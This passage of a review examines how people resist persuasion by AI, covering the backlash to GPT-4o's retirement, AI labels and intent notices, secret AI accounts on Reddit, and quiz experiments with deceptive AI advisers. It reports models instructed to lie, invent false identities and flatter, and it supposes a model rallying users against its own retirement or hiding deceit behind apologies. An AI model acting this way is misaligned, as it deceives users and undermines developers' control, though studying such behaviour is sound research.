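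Lai then used word lists to test whether posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights, such as consent or a say in the decision. Of these posts, 28% did, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among 31 posts with coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief and betrayal was also somewhat more common in posts about lost choice (19% compared with 13%), but that difference could be due to chance.

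Lai calls this pattern "reactance-like" and argues that the forced removal turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is an interpretation, as the posts show only which kinds of language occur together. Nobody measured whether the writers felt angry or threatened, and 381 accounts wrote all 1,482 posts. There are other reasons for caution:

- The two word lists cover neighbouring subjects. A person who complains about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose.
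- Posts that plainly stated that OpenAI had removed a choice, without coercive terms, demanded rights no more often than the rest (15%). The strong result therefore rests on 31 posts, and people who write "forced" may simply write more heatedly about everything.
- The results for rights and for grief are too imprecise to establish that lost choice is linked to one more than the other.
- Campaigners may talk about rights because they expect a company to take rights more seriously than grief.

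A larger study found a similar mix of motives. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 29% cited users' rights or fair treatment. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about switching to an alternative.

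If reactance was part of the protest, users were defending their freedom to keep using a particular model, whereas Jessie's appeals threatened the freedom to leave. People seem to resist whoever restricts an option they value, which for a contented user is the company rather than the chatbot. The same user might barely notice a companion's pleas to stay, because she wasn't planning to leave.

This matters when a company changes a model for safety reasons. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu found that users also complained about such interventions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them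 to oppose its retirement. The model doesn't have to ask for their help. If it did, by telling attached users that its developer was about to take it from them, it could direct their reactance at the developer.

The protest also lasted longer than resistance to smoking bans and speed limits seems to. Posting peaked when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February and then declined gradually. Supporters were still campaigning in October and had begun asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have encouraged them by showing that protest could work. But those who persist are a small, unusually committed group, and their posts don't show how most GPT-4o users felt.

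Later disputes suggest that people don't need to love a model to protest losing it. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports complaints that the replacement, GPT-6.2, is inferior. People can object to a model's quality without feeling that their freedom is threatened. A petition from November, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), fits reactance better. Its supporters accept the new voice mode but want OpenAI to keep the old one alongside it, so that users have the "freedom to choose".

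## Messages labelled as coming from an AI

The new companion chatbot laws require AI labels. These labels can serve several purposes, but they would protect people from persuasion only if people resisted messages because they came from an AI. In most experiments, people who know that a message comes from an AI change their minds about as much as people who don't. Telling people what the AI is trying to do has more effect than telling them it is an AI.

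### The same argument with different authors

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on written arguments. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors by hand. In 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message and another group that a human policy expert had written it. They told a third group nothing about the author.

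Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label. Across all groups, the messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more), and 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more).

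These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large protective effect from the AI label. Even at the end of each interval where the label reduces persuasion most, it would have removed only about 18% of the message's average effect compared with no label, and about 30% compared with a human label. The comparison with no label matters more for policy, because a labelling law would leave human writing unlabelled.

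A small preference for human authors is still quite possible. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who doubted their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, though the interval only just included zero. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more credible than an ordinary label would, and the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views.

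Conversations give a similar result. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 people in Israel five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Half then discussed the questions on Telegram, and the other half read paragraphs about them. The partner or author was either a person or a GPT-4 bot, and participants knew which in advance. They changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with a bot and 23.6% after chatting with a person. They changed 18.4% after reading a bot's paragraphs and 21.2% after reading a person's. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

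This experiment is weaker evidence about labels because the bots and the people said different things. The bots had instructions to be assertive and use examples, while the human partners on Telegram were ordinary participants who had not been asked to persuade anyone. If people resisted the bots a little, the bots' better arguments could have offset that resistance. The experiment also had no group that answered the questions twice without a conversation in between, so some of the changed answers may reflect indecision.

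The wider literature also finds little overall difference. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions.

In the review by Zhou and colleagues, people adapted to artificial partners about as much as to human ones, but they behaved less morally towards them and felt less guilt. The review didn't cover persuasion, but these findings suggest that an AI label might weaken an appeal to pity or obligation more than a good argument for a policy, because the appeal depends more on caring about the speaker.

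### Where an AI label has reduced belief

The clearest exception is *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a study of 554 people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some debated the theory with a chatbot they knew was an AI. Others debated it with the same chatbot but thought it was a trainee journalist, a trainee social worker or a communication student. To support the deception, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

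People's confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 points when they thought they were talking to a person. They also saw the AI as a greater threat to their freedom. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, partly because the Eindhoven studies had linked fewer social cues to less reactance.

Reactance probably doesn't explain much of why the AI was less persuasive. In a statistical analysis, perceived threat to freedom accounted for less than one point of the gap, and its true contribution could be zero. The AI's apparent lack of neutrality accounted for almost four points, which suggests that people distrusted it. As with the robots, perceived agency was a poor predictor of how people responded. Those who saw more agency in the AI changed their beliefs no more or less than others did.

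The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the people in that version of the debate. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, and equally sceptical people stayed in the AI group. The gap would shrink from about 6 points to 4 if the excluded people had changed their confidence by 7 points, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed it at all.

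In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had found no such gap in a similar experiment with 955 people. Their chatbot argued against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs on any topic, and it worked equally well whether they introduced it as an AI or an expert. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, or that they have become warier of chatbots. The two studies differ in topic and date, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

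Labels also have a larger effect when the AI origin is itself evidence against a claim. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. A label saying that AI had generated the image made people believe the post's claim less, by 0.14 standard deviations in the first of two experiments. A photograph seems to be evidence that something happened, and learning that it is synthetic removes that evidence, whereas an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it in this way. The label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

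### Explaining what the AI is trying to do

A label can also fail because people already know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the disclosure rule in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act in the week before it began to apply on 2 August 2026. The rule requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system.

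In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade through facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. Another saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and conceal that it was doing so, which named the policy and quoted the instructions.

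Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the notice about intent. Nearly everyone in the group without a label already knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The notice about intent seems to have worked by giving people persuasion knowledge. In the 1994 model by the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright, a message changes meaning for someone who recognises the tactic behind it. She might, for example, come to see a friendly fact about housing policy as one that somebody selected to win her over. Readers can learn both the tactic and the motive from "this AI is trying to change your mind", but not from "This is an AI".

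The participants' ratings fit this account better than they fit reactance. People who saw the notice about intent recognised the attempt to persuade them more clearly, argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative. Their anger did not detectably rise, and it stayed below 2 on a 7-point scale in every group. Reactance combines anger with negative thoughts, so at most one of its two parts appeared. The researchers measured these responses after the change in attitude, so they can't establish that the responses caused the change.

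This is the strongest protection in any of the labelling experiments, but about half of the persuasive effect remained, even though participants had read that the chatbot would try to influence them and hide it. Participants also had to chat for at least two rounds, while users of a real chatbot could see the notice and leave, which would protect them more. The notice may become less effective once people have seen it many times. It works only if whoever deploys the chatbot is honest about its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audits.

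Warnings are less effective against a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with or flatter its user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever the person had done as justified. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI again made no detectable difference. A warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced people's trust in it and made them less inclined to use it again, but did not change its influence on them.

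But the warning did not detectably change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. A warning may have halved the effect of a policy argument but done so little here because people can argue against a persuader who takes a side, while resisting flattery requires them to argue against themselves. A sycophantic chatbot also seems unlikely to arouse reactance, because it endorses what the user has already chosen.

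Suspicion can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other political party. The stronger version of this warning reduced the correction by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%, and people who read it wrote and argued more. The chatbot had instructions to be truthful, so the warning mostly helped people keep a mistaken belief. A political campaign could use the same tactic to discredit any AI system that contradicts it.

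### Secret AI accounts on Reddit

Labels and warnings can't help when the persuader hides that it is an AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted across 1,515 threads.

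The system wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the one to publish. Some replies came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum. Others were personalised using a second AI model's guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, based on their past posts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, some accounts falsely claimed to be rape survivors, to work with trauma patients or to be Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments included a claim of identity and 65% appealed to personal experience.

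According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. That figure deserves caution because it compares the best of sixteen drafts with whatever ordinary users wrote, and the university has said that the results will not be published. The study also had no openly labelled AI accounts, so it can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

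A label might have mattered more here than in the experiments with policy messages. A factual argument for importing medicines is still sound if readers learn that an AI wrote it, but a claim like "As a trauma counsellor, I've seen this" is then plainly false. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect that labels could reduce persuasion more if AI persuaders adopt a more personal style.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public on 26 April, and many users were furious. The moderators called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and considered legal action. The university gave the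 principal investigator a warning but defended its approval of the project, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The anger fits Brehm's theory, though nobody measured whether it was reactance. Users had lost the chance to decide whether to debate a machine, but they learned this only weeks after the last comment, so they could not react to it while they were being persuaded.

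Becoming angry this late does little to protect people who have already changed their minds. They may no longer remember which comment persuaded them, or they may decide the argument was sound whoever made it. They could also reject the argument later, especially if it depended on an invented life story, but no one has tested how many users did. Most of the people who heard about the experiment had never taken part in an affected discussion. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators alerted a community of 3.8 million users.

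Public anger can still protect people in future by deterring similar experiments. The researchers lost the chance to publish, and other universities now have a reason to refuse such projects. But the forum's existing ban on undisclosed AI content hadn't stopped this experiment, and the moderators found out because the researchers told them. An anonymous influence campaign would have no reason to tell them and no university to discipline it. If Ballot and colleagues are right that people are more open to a human than to an AI, such a campaign would also gain from presenting its AI messages as human.

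### Teaching people to resist

People who can't count on an honest label might learn to recognise persuasion themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial of about fifteen minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers, and finally choose between two responses according to which earns a higher reward. Along the way they see examples of stereotypes, manipulation, emotional appeals and personalised persuasion. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

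Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause. The third helped them book a hotel in New York and gave certain hotels a "Featured" label. The researchers counted the agent as successful if the person paid or picked a hotel it was promoting.

The tutorial reduced the agent's odds of success by 42%. If an agent would otherwise persuade 50 people in 100, it would persuade about 37 after the tutorial. The 95% interval runs from about 26 to 49, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. The study involved no real money, although participants were told to act as if it did. People may be more careful with their own savings, with or without a tutorial.

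It is unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their understanding of AI more highly, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The tutorial taught persuasion tactics as well as how models work, so it may have worked by increasing persuasion knowledge. This resistance did not require the agent to make a mistake first, unlike caution learned from a persuader's errors.

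The tutorial lowered the agents' success rates in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it made people generally more resistant to requests, whether manipulative or legitimate.

They also see some signs of better judgement. Among the people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group (an average of $71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the agent that asked for money for no reason ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages come from small groups. Only about 11 people in the comparison group paid the second agent, so one or two generous people could have produced the difference. The averages also leave out everyone who refused, even though the tutorial was meant to change who refused.

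People who took the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful and more persuasive, even though somewhat fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted. They may have learned to value the agent's information while still making up their own minds, which would be good. But these results don't show that they could tell a harmful request from a helpful one, because the promoted hotels weren't harmful choices.

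A test of selectivity would measure whether the tutorial reduces payments to the manipulative agent more than it reduces donations to the charity. This experiment was far too small for that, with 76 people in one situation and 106 in the other. The researchers tested people straight after the tutorial and never followed up, so the resistance could have faded within a week.

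## Repeated conversations with an AI that argues for wrong answers

Most of the labelling experiments, and the test of the tutorial on AI persuasion, covered a single encounter. Someone who uses an assistant every day has many chances to learn how good its advice is, which could increase her resistance, but she could also become less resistant as she stops paying attention. In two recent projects, people had a series of conversations with an AI that argued for wrong answers some or all of the time. They learned to rely on it less, but only when they had some way of finding out that it was wrong.

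### A quiz with a persuader who may be lying

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an online quiz. Of these, 888 answered ten questions with two possible answers each, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone. Others discussed each question in a chat with either a human persuader or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, but not which kind of partner they had.

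For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, and only the persuader knew which. When Claude had to deny that Charles Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it told one unsure quiz taker that the ship was HMS Endeavour and that the Beagle belonged to Captain Cook. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

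Compliance, meaning giving the answer the persuader argued for, averaged 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. Someone who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time, because the persuader argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Claude therefore raised compliance by about 17 percentage points, and human persuaders by about 10.

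Claude was more persuasive than people were, and the gap was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers gave the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35% when a person did. They gave the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a person did. People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. Claude's honest advice raised that to 82%, and its dishonest advice lowered it to 55%.

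### What was left of Claude's lead at question ten

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders. The gap then shrank by about one point with each further question, which left about four points by question ten. Compliance with human persuaders didn't change detectably over the quiz.

If human persuaders stayed at about 60% throughout, Claude fell from about 73% to about 64%. Since 50% would mean no influence, it kept roughly three-fifths of its initial influence. At the same rate of decline, its lead over human persuaders would have disappeared around question 14, but the quiz had only ten questions, so we don't know whether the decline would have continued.

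The decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. In those cases, quiz takers' compliance fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, from about 53% at the start to about 39% at the end. When Claude argued for right answers, compliance fell by less than half a point per question, which could be chance.

Liu and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 559 people and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, replacing questions about future events with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's lead over human persuaders began at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question, so it was gone by question ten. Again, the decline was clear only for wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first study. That makes the size of the lead uncertain, but the decline doesn't depend on the comparison.

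### Catching the persuader out

Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers noticed the AI arguing for wrong answers and trusted it less afterwards. To test this, they looked for moments when someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Nobody learned the right answers until the end of the study, so these people had to rely on what they already knew. After such a moment, overall compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, and with DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

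This before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the effect. By definition, the questions before someone's first confident refusal include no confident refusals, which makes earlier compliance look high. The same bias should affect the comparison for human persuaders, but compliance with them barely dropped, so the bias is unlikely to explain all of the change with Claude.

Another possible reason for the decline is that language models argue in a repetitive style. Quiz takers may have begun to recognise this style as a set of tactics, which would be a form of persuasion knowledge. The researchers used a newer Claude model to count the repetitive turns of phrase and argument in each conversation. The average was 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders.

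Simpler measures of repetition support this explanation less. About 45% of the words in Claude's messages had appeared in its earlier messages to the same person. For human persuaders the share was 43%, and it grew faster over the quiz. A tiresome style should also have made Claude's arguments for right answers less persuasive, but they lost little or no persuasiveness.

Suspecting that the partner was an AI doesn't seem to explain the decline either. About half of the quiz takers with a human persuader wrongly thought their persuader was an AI. They complied about as much as those who guessed correctly, and their compliance with wrong answers did not fall significantly over the quiz. This analysis was too small to settle the question, but its result is consistent with most of the labelling experiments.

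Claude's confident style could connect the catches to the decline. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did, which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Speakers who turn out to be wrong lose less credibility if they hedged, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident sources lost credibility once their claims proved false.

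### Advisers with a track record

Every persuader in the quiz argued for a mixture of right and wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some people an adviser that was always right and others one that was always wrong. Cameron Jones worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent.

In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model was instructed to persuade them of an assigned answer and was allowed to lie.

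In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some groups saw the right answer after each conversation. The table shows the percentage of participants who switched answers in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
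|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

The percentages in the first two experiments are high partly because the fifth conversation was about the question each participant had been least sure of. Their average confidence in their answer to it was about 22%, and the researchers estimated that around 40% would have switched by chance. The 123 students in Experiment 1 received feedback, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In Experiment 2, the adviser's record made no difference, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of the students it advised.

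Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. It had a harder task than before, because the fifth conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The table leaves out students who got only a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

With feedback, the adviser with the bad record persuaded 21% of students to abandon a correct answer, and the one with the good record persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the adviser with the bad record persuaded 48% and the one with the good record 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

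With feedback, the gap was 46 points, more than ten times the roughly four points that research on commanding language suggests for reactance. However, the conditions were close to ideal for learning. Real advisers are rarely wrong four times in a row, and users rarely find out within seconds each time. Even under these conditions, 61% of the unsure students in Experiment 1 followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times.

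Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. In Experiment 3, the adviser with the good record misled 67% of students who had seen it proved right, but only 38% of those who had not. With about 50 students in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. An AI that was accurate for a long time and then misled its user once would be more likely to succeed if the user had checked its earlier answers.

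Jones and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people mostly start with high trust in an AI adviser and lose it, rather than building it up. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, when it had no track record. After four right answers it won 90%, which was not a significant increase. A new assistant may therefore be able to mislead someone without first earning their trust over weeks.

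### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 adults recruited online. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported what the person already thought.

A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Liu and colleagues' study, quiz takers likewise became warier of an AI that argued for wrong answers but not of a person who did.

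People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so rely more on its past answers when judging its next one. The human advisers were also unconvincing even when they were right. They were ordinary participants, often arguing for an answer they had not chosen, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A good record might help a human expert more than it helped these advisers.

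The participants were not told whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI. They still followed its advice more often than other participants followed a human's.

### Knowing better without being told

The two projects' results seem to conflict on whether people can learn without feedback. Quiz takers became warier of Claude even though nobody told them the right answers, while the students in Jones and colleagues' study learned about their adviser only if they got feedback.

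The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, and some questions were very easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was called Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. A quiz taker whose partner argues for Lassie can tell that something is wrong without being shown the correct answer.

Jones and colleagues chose questions that people got right only about half the time. They also made sure that each participant had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions that the participant discussed. An adviser that is always right then contradicts some of a participant's firm beliefs, while one that is always wrong supports them, so participants can't use what they think they know to check the adviser.

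Even so, the students could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that the adviser defended against their own view, but only 48% of the false ones. Although they rejected many of the false answers, they trusted the adviser just as much in the fifth conversation. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

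Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that true answers have an advantage of about 17 points over false ones among people who are 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point among people who are 50% confident. People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, where a false answer is about as convincing as a true one.

Some of the decline in compliance during the quiz may also have come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than from the people it was trying to persuade. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right, almost always when it was defending a false answer. It did so in 1.9% of first conversations about false answers and 13.3% of fifth ones, partly because Experiment 3 ended with questions that students knew well. If Claude also conceded more often as the quiz went on, compliance would have fallen mainly for wrong answers, even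 if nobody had grown warier. Liu and colleagues did not count concessions. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so any protection that came from concessions may already be gone.

### Effort and payment

Liu and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, and Jones and colleagues did not. This could be another reason their results differ, because people might be more careful when a wrong answer costs them money.

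Paying people for correct answers seems to help only a little when an AI gives them bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) studied a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16% among people with the AI, but people without it reached 27%. With payment, the rate at which people admitted they didn't know also rose from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without the AI.

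Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical use of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems in which a tempting first answer is often wrong, and let them consult an AI assistant that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. Shaw told PsyPost that in the first of the three experiments, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*). People with a faulty assistant got about 31% of the problems right, compared with about 46% for people who worked alone, yet they were more confident in their answers. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice.

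People who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check it than people who know they are guessing. They probably won't look it up later, so they may never get the feedback that would make them more careful.

Enjoying effortful thinking seems to protect people better than knowing the subject. Across Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who enjoyed it were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who had studied more physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly but were no better at resisting the adviser.

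### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with success. They had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking that its labels agreed with those of human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The "flattery" label covered compliments on the participant's intelligence or reasoning, such as "great logic!"

When the adviser and the participant disagreed, the adviser was more likely to win if it used flattery, even after the researchers controlled for the other tactics, the participant's confidence and whether the adviser was defending a true answer. Flattery in the adviser's opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success. For an adviser that would otherwise persuade 70 people in 100, that corresponds to about 85.

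The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An adviser might compliment people who already sound persuadable. Looking only at the opening message and adjusting for the length and tone of what the participant had just written makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive despite using it in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5.

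If the effect is real, it differs from the effect of sycophantic agreement, because the adviser praised people's reasoning while trying to change their minds. Telling someone "you're really sharp" takes away none of their options, so it gives them little cause for reactance. The praise may also make it more awkward to keep arguing.

Advisers often used another kind of politeness, first acknowledging the participant's view, as in "I see why you'd think that, but...". Considered alone, this tactic was instead associated with less success, but the association disappeared when the researchers considered all the tactics together. Advisers probably used such phrases most with people who were already resisting.

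### Mistaking deceit for error

People who received feedback in Experiment 1 noticed how often their adviser was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 when it had always been right in the first four conversations, 4.6 when it had been right half the time and 5.6 when it had always been wrong.

Participants were much worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. They rated how likely it was that the adviser had made mistakes or had bad information, and separately how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9, so participants found both explanations likely and hardly distinguished between them. Only the second was true, since GPT-4.5, the model behind the adviser, could answer the questions correctly when asked to.

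The two explanations, error and deceit, call for different responses. If an assistant gets a train time wrong by mistake, it makes sense to check the next train time and keep using the assistant for recipes. But if it misstated the time to sell a more expensive ticket, its hotel recommendations are suspect too. Concern about deception can't protect people who take deceit for error. A system that steered users towards somebody else's goal could apologise whenever they caught it giving a wrong answer, and lose only as much trust as a careless one would.

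People's ratings also did not match their behaviour. In Experiment 1, participants said they would be unlikely to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life (2.5 out of 7), but 61% followed it in the fifth conversation. In Experiment 2, participants got no feedback but still rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 compared with 4.0). They then followed both equally often. Earlier experiments showed a similar mismatch between reactance and compliance.

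### Caution without anger

The growing resistance in these experiments looks like learned caution rather than reactance. People use an algorithm less after watching it err, a finding that *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) traces to a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

Quiz takers became clearly more resistant only to Claude's wrong answers. If they had been defending their freedom, they should also have become more resistant to its right answers, which it pressed for in the same confident style. In Experiment 3, the same kind of adviser pressed students in the same way whether or not they got feedback. If pressure alone had turned students against it, the adviser should have lost influence in both groups.

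The one-line hints in Experiment 3 support the same conclusion. These hints gave a supposedly correct answer, with no argument, praise or follow-up. Students who got feedback learned to discount hints from a bad source, following 6% of them in the final round compared with 25% from a good source. Students who got no feedback followed 16% from a bad source and 19% from a good one. Those who got feedback seem to have learned how reliable the source's answers were.

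Neither project measured anger or perceived threats to freedom, so some participants may also have felt reactance. Comparing good and bad advisers would not reveal it if it was equally strong towards both. Finding out that an adviser has misled you four times is also annoying, and students in Experiment 1 liked the always-wrong adviser less. Annoyance may have made them more cautious, but if it also depended on feedback, it can't be the main reason for their caution.

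Caution and reactance can both lead people to refuse and to think less of whoever is advising them. Both also depend on what people notice, since people don't learn caution from errors they never discover. A persuader can therefore weaken reactance by softening its wording and weaken caution by hiding the right answer.

Reactance does a poor job of separating harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas caution responds to whether the source has been right. In the quiz, resistance to wrong advice grew, while resistance to correct advice stayed about the same. No other experiment on resistance to AI discussed so far found such a useful pattern.

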